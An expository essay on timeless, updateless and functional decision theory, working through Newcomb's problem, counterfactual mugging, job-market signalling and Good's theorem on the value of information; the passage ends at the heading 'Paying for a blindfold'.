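# Timeless and updateless decision theory on refusing to buy evidence

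## What it means to buy evidence, and to choose a policy

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. This includes when it should pay to get evidence and when it should pay to give evidence to others. Under most theories, the agent considers each purchase by itself and decides whether it is worth the price to the agent at that point. Under a smaller family of theories, which includes timeless and updateless decision theory, the agent considers what it would be best to do across all the situations it might have been in. The two approaches can give different answers about whether to buy evidence at all.

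A worker applying for a job knows that she is good at it, but the employer can't tell. She can pay to take a test that would settle the question, and show the employer the result. Judged alone, taking the test is the right decision if the better wage is worth more than the fee. But if good workers always take the test, an employer who understands this will conclude that anyone without a certificate is less able, and will pay them less. The worker might have been less able herself, and then her only protection would have been that good workers often go untested too. So she considers refusing the test and giving up the higher wage, in keeping with a rule that would have protected her if she had been less able.

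This set-up is well known in economics. In *The Theory of "Screening," Education, and the Distribution of Income*, Stiglitz (1975) studied workers who know their own ability when employers do not, and who can buy a perfectly accurate test. He showed that when all the able workers buy it, both they and the less able can end up with less than if nobody had. But each of Stiglitz's workers already knows their own ability and chooses in their own interest. The idea of an able worker declining the test for the sake of the less able worker she might have been comes from combining his kind of model with a different theory of choice. That combination seems to have no standard name and no published defence of its own.

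### Probability, updating and expected utility

A walker has to decide whether to bring an umbrella. She gives rain a probability of 0.6, where a probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly she expects something. She also has preferences, which numbers called utilities represent: 10 for a dry walk with her hands free, 5 for a dry walk with an umbrella to carry, 0 for getting wet. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable that outcome is if she performs the act:

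EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here U(o) is the utility of outcome o, and P_A(o) is its probability on the supposition that she does A. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. The example is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, which also shows that the sizes of the utilities matter, not just their order. With utilities of 8, 4 and 2 in place of 10, 5 and 0, the outcomes rank the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4.

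Now let her look at the sky before she goes. Suppose, as an addition to the encyclopedia's example, that she starts with these probabilities:

| | Dark sky | Clear sky |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| No rain | 0.1 | 0.3 |

These numbers are her prior, the probabilities she holds before she takes the new information into account. She looks up and sees a clear sky. Updating means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what she has observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the standard procedure in two steps. She first assigns zero to every possibility the observation rules out, which removes the dark-sky column. She then scales up the rest to sum to 1. The 0.1 and 0.3 become 0.25 and 0.75, so her probability of rain falls from 0.6 to a posterior of 0.25. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 7.5, against 5 for taking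 it.

### Acts and policies

An act is one thing done in one situation, such as leaving the umbrella at home this morning. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might face. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes policies as mappings from observations to actions. The walker may see a dark sky or a clear one, and in either case she can take the umbrella or leave it, so she has four policies. She can rank them by her prior before she looks up. Always taking the umbrella scores 5, always leaving it scores 4, taking it only under a dark sky scores 6, and taking it only under a clear sky scores 3.

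The best of the four policies consists of the acts she would choose after seeing each kind of sky. This is usually true, which is why people seldom need the distinction. The agreement holds because neither the rain nor the sky depends on her policy. It can fail when someone predicts what she would do and acts on the prediction.

The standard illustration is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the bargain but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, paying costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing. Judged from the desert, however, a policy of paying does much better than a policy of promising and then keeping the money. If the driver is as good at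 recognising an honest promise as a false one (an assumption that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unstated), an agent who pays expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while one who breaks her promise expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

Her preferences are the same in the city as in the desert, but she now knows that the driver took her. Comparing acts holds that fact fixed, while comparing policies lets it vary with the policy. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that she should pay. They argue that if it would be rational to bind herself to an action in advance, it is rational to behave predictably as though she had. They also report that some causal decision theorists conclude instead that rational agents may properly want to bind themselves to acts that will later be irrational to perform.

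The job applicant's choice has the same two levels. Her act is to take or decline the test now, as an able worker. Her policy covers what she does if she is able and what she does if she is not, such as "take the test if able, decline it otherwise" or "decline it either way." The case as described does not establish that an employer responds to her policy in anything like the way the driver does, and this is a substantial assumption.

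### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

Acts themselves can be ranked in more than one way, and the usual test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000. An opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that she would leave the transparent one behind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the payoffs as follows:

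| | She takes only the opaque box | She takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Forecast: both | nothing | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that she would most like to learn she had done. P_A(o) in the formula above is then the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given that she does A. If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice she makes, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking two has 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box.

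Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Her choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, so she must use the same probability, x, that the box is full whichever act she is considering. Taking only the opaque box then has an expected value of $1,000,000 × x, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of x. A follower of CDT therefore takes both and usually gets $1,000.

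*Newcomb's Problem*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes Nozick's remark that people divided almost evenly on the problem, with each half thinking the other half silly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 31% of the academic philosophers who answered favoured taking one box and 39% favoured two, while 21% of the 48 decision theorists favoured one and 73% favoured two.

Causal theorists answer the complaint that one-boxers end up rich by saying that the problem rewards irrationality. Some also concede that the disposition to take one box can be worth having. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, CDT can allow that an agent who foresees the problem should cultivate this disposition, since it will cause the predictor to fill the box. Taking one box when the moment comes is still irrational on this view. A causal theorist could similarly tell the job applicant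 that it might have been worth becoming the sort of person who declines the test, but that she should take it now that it is in front of her and her ability is known. Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory all reject giving different verdicts on the policy and the act.

### Three ways of buying evidence

People pay for evidence for quite different reasons, and an argument that works for one may be worthless for another.

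The most familiar reason to buy evidence is to learn something. The walker might pay for a weather forecast, which is worth money to her only if some possible result would change what she does. Such evidence is private, in that she gains from it through her own later choice, whether or not anyone else sees it. There is a strong presumption against a policy of refusing private evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a commonplace of economic theory that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. She can disregard any information that turns out to be useless.

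The job applicant already knows what the certificate would prove. She is paying to show it to the employer, and everything she stands to gain depends on how the employer reacts. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gave the classic account of such purchases. In his model, an employer cannot see how productive an applicant is, and so moves from a prior to a posterior about her productivity by looking at indices, such as age, which she cannot choose, and signals, such as education, which she can acquire at a cost. A signal separates good applicants from bad only if it costs the good ones less, because otherwise everyone would buy the same amount of it. The certificate is simpler in this respect because its test measures ability directly, so a less able applicant could not get one at any price.

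When an agent gets evidence to show to others, the agent's private gain is a poor guide to the overall gain. Autor (2016), introducing Spence's paper to economics students, points out that people may have an incentive to disclose information whose net value to society is zero or negative. Advice to disregard useless information doesn't help the agent much, because someone else would have to disregard it. An employer who sees no certificate may draw conclusions from its absence, and the less able worker cannot prevent this. An argument about refusing to show evidence therefore has to include the observer's response to silence, which plays no part in the walker's decision about the forecast.

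A person may also do something unpleasant because having done it would be good news. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people do this. They had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water, before and after physical exercise. Some heard that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a long life expectancy, and others heard that tolerating it for less time was. The students' tolerance shifted in whichever direction they believed to be healthy, although how long they endured the cold could not change the heart they had.

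The smoking lesion, a well-known thought experiment, raises the same issue. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a follower of EDT gives up a pleasure worth $1,000 because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, while a follower of CDT smokes. Some refined versions of EDT also recommend smoking. The dispute is over whether a correlation gives someone a reason to act when the act does not affect the thing she cares about.

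Unlike the students, the applicant already knows that she is able, so her choice to take or decline the test gives her no evidence about her ability. A critic may still suspect a related mistake, since declining now causes no benefit to a less able self who does not exist. A defender has to answer that objection by arguing for choosing by policy, because facts about tests or wages cannot answer it.

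### Conservation of expected evidence

One piece of probability theory constrains all of these purchases. A person's prior must equal the average of her possible posteriors, each weighted by how likely she thinks she is to arrive at it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives the law that name and derives it in two lines. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up:

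P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

Suppose an employer's prior that an applicant is able is 1/2, and the applicant takes a perfect test. The employer's belief that she is able is equally likely to go to 1 or to 0, so its average after the test is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, the same as the prior. An easier test gives the same average. If every able applicant passes and so do half of the others, three quarters of all applicants pass. Passing raises the employer's belief to only 2/3 and failing lowers it to 0, but the small rise is more likely than the large fall, so the average is again 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2.

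So nobody can plan to gather evidence that will, on average, confirm what she already believes. Yudkowsky gives an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote in 1631 that their accusers took both a wicked life and a virtuous life as proof of guilt. If one of these is evidence of guilt, the other must be evidence against it. Similarly, an employer who would think better of an applicant on seeing a certificate must think at least slightly worse of her on seeing none, as long as the employer had thought both possible.

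The law holds relative to the prior of the person whose belief is in question. The employer cannot expect, on average, to think more highly of the applicant after the test, but she can be certain that the employer will, because she knows that she will pass and that the employer's belief will go from 1/2 to 1. If she did not know her own ability and shared the employer's prior, she would expect the employer's belief to average 1/2 whether or not she took the test. Stiglitz makes a similar observation about workers who know nothing about their own ability except how ability is distributed in the population. If they are risk-averse, they will never pay for the test, since it makes their income more variable and, after the fee, lower on average.

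That last step depends on how pay follows belief. In Stiglitz's basic model, a worker's wage is the average productivity of the group in which the market places her, so if the employer's average belief doesn't change, neither does the average wage. This need not hold under other arrangements. Suppose the employer hires only applicants whose probability of being able is above 0.6. At a prior of 1/2, an untested applicant never gets the job, while one who takes the perfect test gets it half the time. Even an applicant who had no idea of her own ability could then have good reason to pay for the test.

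## How timeless and updateless theories choose

Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory grew out of two ideas, which Soares and Fallenstein (2014) treat as separate insights in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. The first, which they call policy selection, is that an agent should rank whole policies by her prior, without first updating on what she has observed. The second, which they call logical counterfactuals, is that she should treat her choice as the output of a computation that may also be running elsewhere. The job applicant's refusal needs policy selection in particular, because the less able worker she might have been does not exist and so is not making a choice alongside her.

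### One computation in several places

If two working calculators add 6288 and 1048, both display 7336, although neither affects the other. Both displays depend on the same arithmetic, a connection Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. They distinguish it from mere correlation, as when a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. Buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

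Decisions can be connected in the same way. Soares and Fallenstein consider a prisoner's dilemma between two identical, deterministic agents, who must each cooperate or defect without communicating. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent assigns a fixed probability p to the other agent's cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2p to her and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so she defects whatever p is. Her copy does the same, and they get 1 each. But two identical agents cannot act differently, so the payoffs of 3 and 0 are impossible. An agent who recognises this compares only 2 and 1, so she cooperates even if she cares only about her own payoff.

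Yudkowsky turned this into a general procedure, which the August 2009 post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarises. An agent should choose as though she controlled the output of the abstract computation she is running. She draws a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, and adds a node for the computation's output, which she does not yet know. After accounting for what she already knows about her situation, she supposes that the node has a particular value, follows the arrows to everything that depends on it, and calculates the expected utility. She does this for each possible value and acts on the one with the highest expected utility.

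Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) gives a longer account and presents the theory as an extension of the networks that causal theorists already use. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's computation to both her act and the predictor's forecast. She therefore assumes that the act and the forecast change together, and takes one box. In Solomon's problem, a relative of the smoking lesion, no arrow runs from her computation to the hidden condition she worries about, so she acts as a causal theorist would.

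### Ranking outputs by the prior

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in August 2009, in a blog post called *Towards a New Decision Theory*, partly because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish the details of TDT soon. In Dai's set-up, the agent is a program, S. Her memories and everything she perceives make up an input, X, and she has to return an output, Y. The world is a larger program that runs S as one of its parts. Since she does not know which world is hers, she considers many of them, and proceeds as follows:

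1. She takes a candidate output Y, and supposes that S returns Y whenever it receives X.
2. She works out how each possible world would then go. This includes worlds where some other program is bound to give the same output as S, such as a predictor's model of her.
3. She weights the results by the probabilities she started with, and adds them up.
4. She does the same for every other output, and returns the one with the highest total.

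In this procedure, her observation only determines which of her outputs she is choosing. Even when she sees something inconsistent with a world, she never sets that world's probability to zero.

Usually this makes no difference. Suppose that her output has no influence on whether she receives X, and divide the possible worlds into those where she receives it and those where she doesn't. The total for an output Y is then

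Σ P(w) × U(w, Y) over worlds with X + Σ P(w) × U(w, Y) over worlds without X

where P(w) is the prior probability of a world w, and U(w, Y) is the utility of how it goes if she returns Y on receiving X. Updating on X removes the second sum and divides the first by P(X). Dividing by a constant does not change how the outputs rank. Removing the second sum does not change it either, provided that the worlds without X would go the same way whatever she would have done on receiving X. The two methods can therefore disagree only if her response to an observation matters in some world where she does not make that observation, or affects whether she makes it at all.

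Dai illustrates the ordinary case with an urn of five red and five white balls. An agent predicts the colour of each ball before it is drawn, and she scores higher the more probability she gave to the colour that appears. She begins with a probability of 1/2 for red. If the first ball is red, her best probability for red on the next draw is 4/9, since four of the remaining nine balls are red. An agent who updates would give the same answer, but the updateless agent reaches it by choosing the rule for turning past draws into predictions that has the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could be drawn.

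Dai corrected a flaw in the original rule in February 2010. An agent who follows the original rule chooses her output for one input at a time, so she may fail to coordinate with what she would do on another. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to her, and lets her choose between $10 and $20, but pays her nothing unless she would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. On seeing heads, she has to guess what she would have chosen on tails. If she thinks it more than 2/3 likely that she would have chosen $10, she does better to choose $10 now, even though she would get $20 if she chose $20 on both heads and tails.

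Under the corrected theory, UDT 1.1, she compares whole policies instead. Choosing $20 on either side scores 20, choosing $10 on either side scores 10, and the two mixed policies score nothing. She picks the best of the four without having to guess about herself. As a formula, the rule is

π* = argmax_π Σ_w P(w) × U(w, π)

Here π is a policy, U(w, π) is the utility of the outcome in world w if the agent's policy is π, and "argmax" picks the policy with the largest sum. When the agent observes x, she does what π* prescribes for x.

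Functional decision theory (FDT) is a later statement of much the same approach. For each available act, an agent supposes that her decision function outputs that act and that everything that subjunctively depends on the function changes to match. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that she still responds to evidence, though in an unusual way. When a CDT agent receives a blackmail letter, she conditions her probabilities on having received it. An FDT agent instead considers her decision function's output for the input "I have received a letter" rather than for "I have received nothing." Their formula ranges over acts, but they say in a footnote that they prefer a version that ranges over policies. As far as they know, the difference matters only when several agents are involved.

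None of these theories is mathematically complete. A deterministic agent can have only one output for a given input, so asking what would happen if she had another means asking about something logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein show how this can go wrong for an agent who evaluates policies by searching for proofs of what would follow from each. If she is evaluating a program that always returns "low," she can prove that it never returns "medium." Since anything follows from a contradiction, she can then prove that returning "medium" would have the best result imaginable. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal makes the related objection that they do not explain how to work out what would happen under such suppositions. The difficulty is less pressing in the standard thought experiments, which specify what would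 happen under each policy.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) presents the best-known case in which updating changes the answer. Omega, an honest being that can reliably predict what people would do, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the $100. Nesov adds that the deal will never be repeated, so she cannot hope to make the money back later.

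| Policy | Result on tails | Result on heads | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A follower of UDT judges policies by her prior, which gives each side of the coin a probability of 1/2. A policy of paying is worth 1/2 × (−$100) + 1/2 × $10,000 = $4,950, so she pays. Followers of CDT and EDT update on tails, which reduces the probability of heads to zero. They then compare losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuse.

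Dai represents the problem as a short program that runs once for each side of the coin, with the agent starting with $100 each time. If she pays when asked, she ends with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. If she refuses, she ends with $100 on both. The difference is again $4,950. Dai also notes that Omega need not be a perfect predictor, as long as paying makes the prediction of payment sufficiently more likely. If Omega is right with probability r whichever policy she has, paying raises her expected reward on heads by (2r − 1) × $10,000. This exceeds the $100 she loses on tails when r is above 0.505.

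*counterfactual mugging*, a reference entry from the LessWrong forum where these theories developed, reports general agreement that someone who can commit to paying in advance should do so. The dispute is over what she should do if she never had the chance. Even the agreement depends on when she can commit. Suppose Omega bases its prediction on a scan of her brain. A follower of CDT would commit before the scan, because doing so would cause Omega to predict that she will pay. After the scan but before the toss, she would refuse, because committing could no longer affect the prediction and could only cost her money. A follower of EDT would normally commit at either time, because she sees her commitment as good evidence of what Omega has predicted. She changes her mind only when she sees the coin. A follower of UDT makes the same choice at every stage.

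### Why timeless decision theory is not enough

In TDT as Yudkowsky first described it, the agent refuses to pay. Her computation seems to run both when she decides whether to hand over the money and in Omega's prediction, much as it does in Newcomb's problem, so one might expect her to pay. But she compares the computation's possible outputs using probabilities that she has already updated. The prediction earns her money only if the coin lands heads, and she has seen tails, so the $10,000 has a weight of zero.

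*Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, a July 2009 post by Yudkowsky, includes a version of the mugging among several problems for which he had no general theory. Some summaries instead call TDT's answer undefined. This view has some merit, because the 2010 manuscript breaks off before giving the promised formal algorithm. One could also draw the agent's graph so that the heads world keeps its original weight. An agent who used that graph would pay, but she would do so because someone had manually restored the prior.

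Widening the idea of a copy does not solve the problem either. The agent could regard the self who would have seen heads as a near-duplicate and care about her as people care about themselves five minutes from now. But after updating, the agent gives no probability to a world in which that self exists, so her concern has no effect on the calculation, however much she cares. Cooperation between counterfactual selves therefore depends on updatelessness, and TDT's treatment of copies cannot replace it.

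Soares and Fallenstein give an example where an agent needs both ideas. A researcher has read the source code of a wealthy artificial agent and can predict what she will do. He has also built a virus that, once released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless she sends $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is quite sure that she will pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs her less than refusing, so a CDT agent pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. A CDT agent who chose by policy would refuse, and so would never face the demand.

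In a variant called retro blackmail, the researcher takes a copy of the agent's original code before the agent has a chance to commit. Nothing the agent does now can cause that copy to behave differently. A causal theorist therefore pays, even if she chooses by policy, because she treats the copy's decision as fixed. To refuse, she has to treat the copy's decision and her own as the same output.

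A person who updates might still pay in the mugging if Omega makes its prediction by running a detailed simulation of her, since she may wonder whether she is the simulation. If she is, the coin may really have landed heads, and paying would earn the money. Soares and Fallenstein remark similarly that an updateless agent acts as if she could not tell whether she is observing the virus or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction. But this argument works only if the predictor creates something that the agent could mistake herself for, and an employer who reasons in general terms about what able applicants tend to do does not.

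### What one counterfactual self can do for another

The agent who pays Omega bears a cost so that she would have gained if the coin had landed the other way. In general, cooperation between counterfactual selves takes place when an agent follows a policy under which she bears a cost c in one possible world, A, and gains a benefit b in another, B, because she would bear the cost in A. The two worlds are alternatives, so the self who gains can never repay the self who loses. If P(A) and P(B) are their prior probabilities, the policy is worth having when

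P(B) × b > P(A) × c

The prior thus determines how the agent weighs a loss to one self against a gain to the other. Losing $1 in A is acceptable if it brings a gain of more than P(A)/P(B) dollars in B. With a fair coin, any gain above $100 would justify paying Omega $100, and Omega offers $10,000. If the coin were biased towards the side on which Omega asks for money, paying would still be the better policy as long as the probability of that side was below 100/101, or about 99%.

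A policy can be worth following even if it loses much more in one case than it gains in another, as long as the losing case is unlikely enough. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who will ruin both herself and her victim, at a cost of $1,000,000 each, unless the victim pays $1,000. She threatens only people she predicts will pay. Suppose there is a 0.0009 probability that she mistakes someone who would refuse for someone who would pay. A person with a policy of paying always loses $1,000, while a person with a policy of refusing loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. A follower of FDT therefore refuses, even after she receives the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. Refusing then loses her $999,000 more than paying would, but the same policy saves her $1,000 in the far more likely case where the blackmailer predicts correctly. If the probability of a mistake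 were above 0.001, she would pay.

All of this assumes that the agent's prior contains the right worlds with the right probabilities. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raises the question of where the two probabilities of 1/2 come from, given that the agent has already seen the coin. Those probabilities describe the position of someone who has not seen it, so she needs a reason to keep using them. She might also have been unsure whether she would meet Omega or a rival who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. If her prior gave the rival a probability of q and Omega a probability of 1 − q, a policy of paying would be worth (1 − q) × $4,950 and refusing would be worth q × $10,000, which makes refusing the better policy once q is above about 0.33. An agent who chooses by her prior has to count all her counterfactual selves, because a policy that helps one may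 harm another.

Insurance involves a similar exchange. A homeowner whose house never burns down has paid premiums that would have helped her only if it had. But she pays before she knows whether there will be a fire, so she can justify the premium by her expected utility at the time. The payer in the mugging is more like a homeowner who is first asked for a premium after a year without a fire, by an insurer who would have covered her only if she were the kind of person who would pay it. The main philosophical objection to updateless reasoning is that she may have no reason to pay once she knows which world is actual.

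The exchange also requires that what happens in one world depend on what the agent would do in the other. Omega creates this dependence by predicting in the heads world what she would do in the tails world. If nobody in B responds to what she would do in A, then b is zero and the cost in A brings her no benefit. This is easy to forget because the formula makes it look as though she could simply transfer money between worlds.

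In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, both parties exist, so each one's cooperation benefits the other in the same world. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, two psychological twins leave with $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. To justify cooperating, each twin only has to accept that the two of them will choose alike, which she can do while updating on everything she sees. She does not have to give any weight to a world she knows is not actual. The agent who pays Omega, by contrast, ends up $100 poorer than if she had been the kind of person who refuses, and nobody else in her world is better off for it.

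The able job applicant who declines the test is in the position of the agent who pays. Her cost, c, is the higher wage she could have had, less the fee. The benefit, b, would go to the less able worker she might have been, as a better wage for people without a certificate. The exchange rate depends on how likely she was to be able in the first place. Scott Garrabrant's card game, in which a player does better overall if she declines to show a low card, has the same form. But the applicant has no Omega, whose reliable prediction connects the two worlds by stipulation. The employer's beliefs about untested workers would have to connect them instead, and b is only as large as her policy's effect on those beliefs.

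### The symmetric mugging

A natural objection to paying in counterfactual mugging is that the payer has lost $100, and the money she would have won is no consolation. Chris Leong and the LessWrong contributor cousin_it independently proposed a version that avoids this objection. The *counterfactual mugging* entry calls it the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega tosses a coin and asks for $100 whichever way it lands, then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

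| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Pay on neither | $0 | $0 |

An agent who pays on both sides is certain to gain $9,900, while one who never pays gains nothing. The table has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma between the self who sees heads and the self who sees tails. If the agent sees heads and treats what she would have done on tails as fixed, refusing always leaves her $100 better off. If she reasons this way on both sides, she gets nothing on either. A follower of UDT pays on both sides because, by the prior, each payment has an expected cost of 1/2 × $100 and an expected gain of 1/2 × $10,000, whatever she would do on the other side.

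This is a stronger case for paying than the original, because the payer does better in the actual world, whichever world that is. It shows that an agent who never considers what she would have done in other circumstances can predictably lose money. Supporters have argued that there is no case in which an agent who ignores her counterfactual selves is certain to do better than one who considers them. They also think it would be arbitrary to pay in the symmetric version but refuse in the original.

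An agent who has seen heads and updated on it can still have a principled reason to pay. Omega's payment in her own world depends on its prediction of what she would have done on tails. If she thinks her reasoning would have run the same way on tails, her decision to pay now is excellent evidence that Omega predicted payment, and a follower of EDT will pay for that reason. A follower of TDT will also pay if she counts the reasoning on heads and the reasoning on tails as one computation. She may not, because the two selves have different inputs and need not choose alike. But if she does, she can collect her $9,900 without giving any weight to the world where the coin landed tails.

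The symmetric version is therefore good evidence that an agent should consider how her decisions fit together across different observations, but weaker evidence that she should accept a loss in the actual world for the sake of a gain in another. The able applicant needs this second, stronger principle if she keeps losing the higher wage and gets nothing in return from her policy in the world where she is able.

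## Evidence bought to learn something

The job applicant may have a reason to refuse her test because an employer will react to what she shows. An agent who buys evidence only to guide her own choices does not face such a reaction. By a well-known theorem, she cannot expect to lose by looking at free evidence. An updateless agent has fewer reasons than other agents to avoid evidence, even though she sometimes acts as if she had not seen it.

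### Good's theorem

The theorem is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967, but it is older. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) credits Janina Hosiasson, who proved it in 1931, and notes that Frank Ramsey also knew of it but never published it.

Suppose an agent can take a bet that pays her 100 if some proposition A is true and loses her 60 if it is false. Her prior for A is 1/2. Taking the bet is worth 1/2 × 100 − 1/2 × 60 = 20 in expectation, and declining it is worth 0, so she takes it. If she can find out whether A is true before she decides, she will take the bet only if A is true, which is worth 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 0 = 50. The information is therefore worth 30 to her, which is the loss of 60 she would avoid if A is false, multiplied by the 1/2 probability that it is.

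Most evidence is less conclusive. Suppose she can have a tip instead of the answer, and the tip is right 80% of the time whether A is true or false. After a tip that A is true, her probability for A is 0.8 and the bet is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68. After a tip that A is false, the bet is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 60 = −28, so she declines it. The two tips are equally likely, so she expects 1/2 × 68 = 34, and the tip is worth 34 − 20 = 14. If the tip were right only 60% of the time, the bet would be worth 36 after one tip and 4 after the other. She would take it either way and expect 20, the same as without the tip. The tip would change her beliefs but not her choice, so it would be worth nothing but do her no harm.

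The general proof is short. Let E₁, ..., Eₙ be the things she might learn, exactly one of which is true, and let EU(a | Eᵢ) be the expected utility of act a once she has learned Eᵢ. If she doesn't look, she has to choose one act for all the cases, and the best she can do is

max_a Σᵢ P(Eᵢ) × EU(a | Eᵢ)

If she looks, she can choose a different act in each case, and she expects

Σᵢ P(Eᵢ) × max_a EU(a | Eᵢ)

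Let a* be the act she would have chosen without looking. Whatever she learns, a* is still available, so the best act at that point is at least as good as a*. This holds for every Eᵢ, so it also holds on average. Looking is strictly better if there is some chance she will learn something that makes another act better than a*.

The theorem is about what she can expect, and she may still be unlucky. Pettigrew gives an example in which the weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying indoors is worth 8 in any weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out is worth 7 on average, so she would stay in. If it is in fact windy and she learns only that it is not raining, the expected value of going out rises to 10. She goes out and gets 6, when she would have got 8 had she learned nothing. But she could not have known this beforehand. By her prior,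 it is worth finding out whether it is raining, because this raises her expected value from 8 to 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 8, or about 9.3.

### What the theorem assumes

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the standard conditions for the theorem. One is that the agent's acts do not affect the probabilities of the states she is uncertain about. This condition fails for a cook who checks on a soufflé, because opening the oven may make it collapse. Another is dynamic consistency, meaning that the agent will later choose as she now plans to. The conditions also require probabilities to behave normally when there are infinitely many possibilities.

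Pettigrew adds that the evidence must be true and must come from a partition, a set of possible findings of which exactly one is true. In one of his examples, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner will say "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. The agent can take a gamble that wins her 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses her 2 otherwise. The gamble is worth 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 2 = −1/3 by her prior, so she would decline it. But if she simply conditions on what the owner says, her probability of teal rises to 1/2 after either answer. She would then take the gamble every time, so she does better by her prior not to ask.

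These beliefs violate the conservation of expected evidence, since her probability of teal is certain to rise from 1/3 to 1/2. The problem disappears if she knows how the owner picks his answers and conditions on which answer he gave. If he says "teal or ochre", she learns that the handkerchief is ochre and declines. If he says "rose or teal", her probability of teal is 1/2 and she accepts. Asking is now worth 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. An agent who seems to have a reason to avoid evidence may therefore just be interpreting it badly.

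### The same result for an updateless agent

An updateless agent chooses among policies. If she can find out whether A is true before she bets, she has four of them:

| Policy | Value by the prior |
|---|---|
| Take the bet only if A is true | 50 |
| Take it either way | 20 |
| Decline it either way | 0 |
| Take it only if A is false | −30 |

If she can't look, she can choose only between the two middle policies. Looking adds two more policies, one of which is better than both of those, and she can ignore the other.

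This gives a second, one-step proof. For every act she could perform without looking, she could instead look and then perform that act whatever she sees. If nobody responds to whether she looks, and looking is free, the two policies have the same result in every possible world. So the best policy available with the evidence is at least as good as the best one available without it.

The argument works for any fixed ranking of policies, as long as she ranks two policies equally when they have the same results in every world and carries out the policy she chooses. She doesn't have to maximise expected utility, and it doesn't matter how she would revise her beliefs. The argument also holds when other people predict how she will act and respond to their predictions, a situation in which agents who update can do badly.

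When nobody responds to her policy in any way, an updateless agent makes the same choices as an updating one. She therefore buys the same evidence at the same prices, and being updateless gives her no additional reason to refuse evidence.

### Paying for a blindfold

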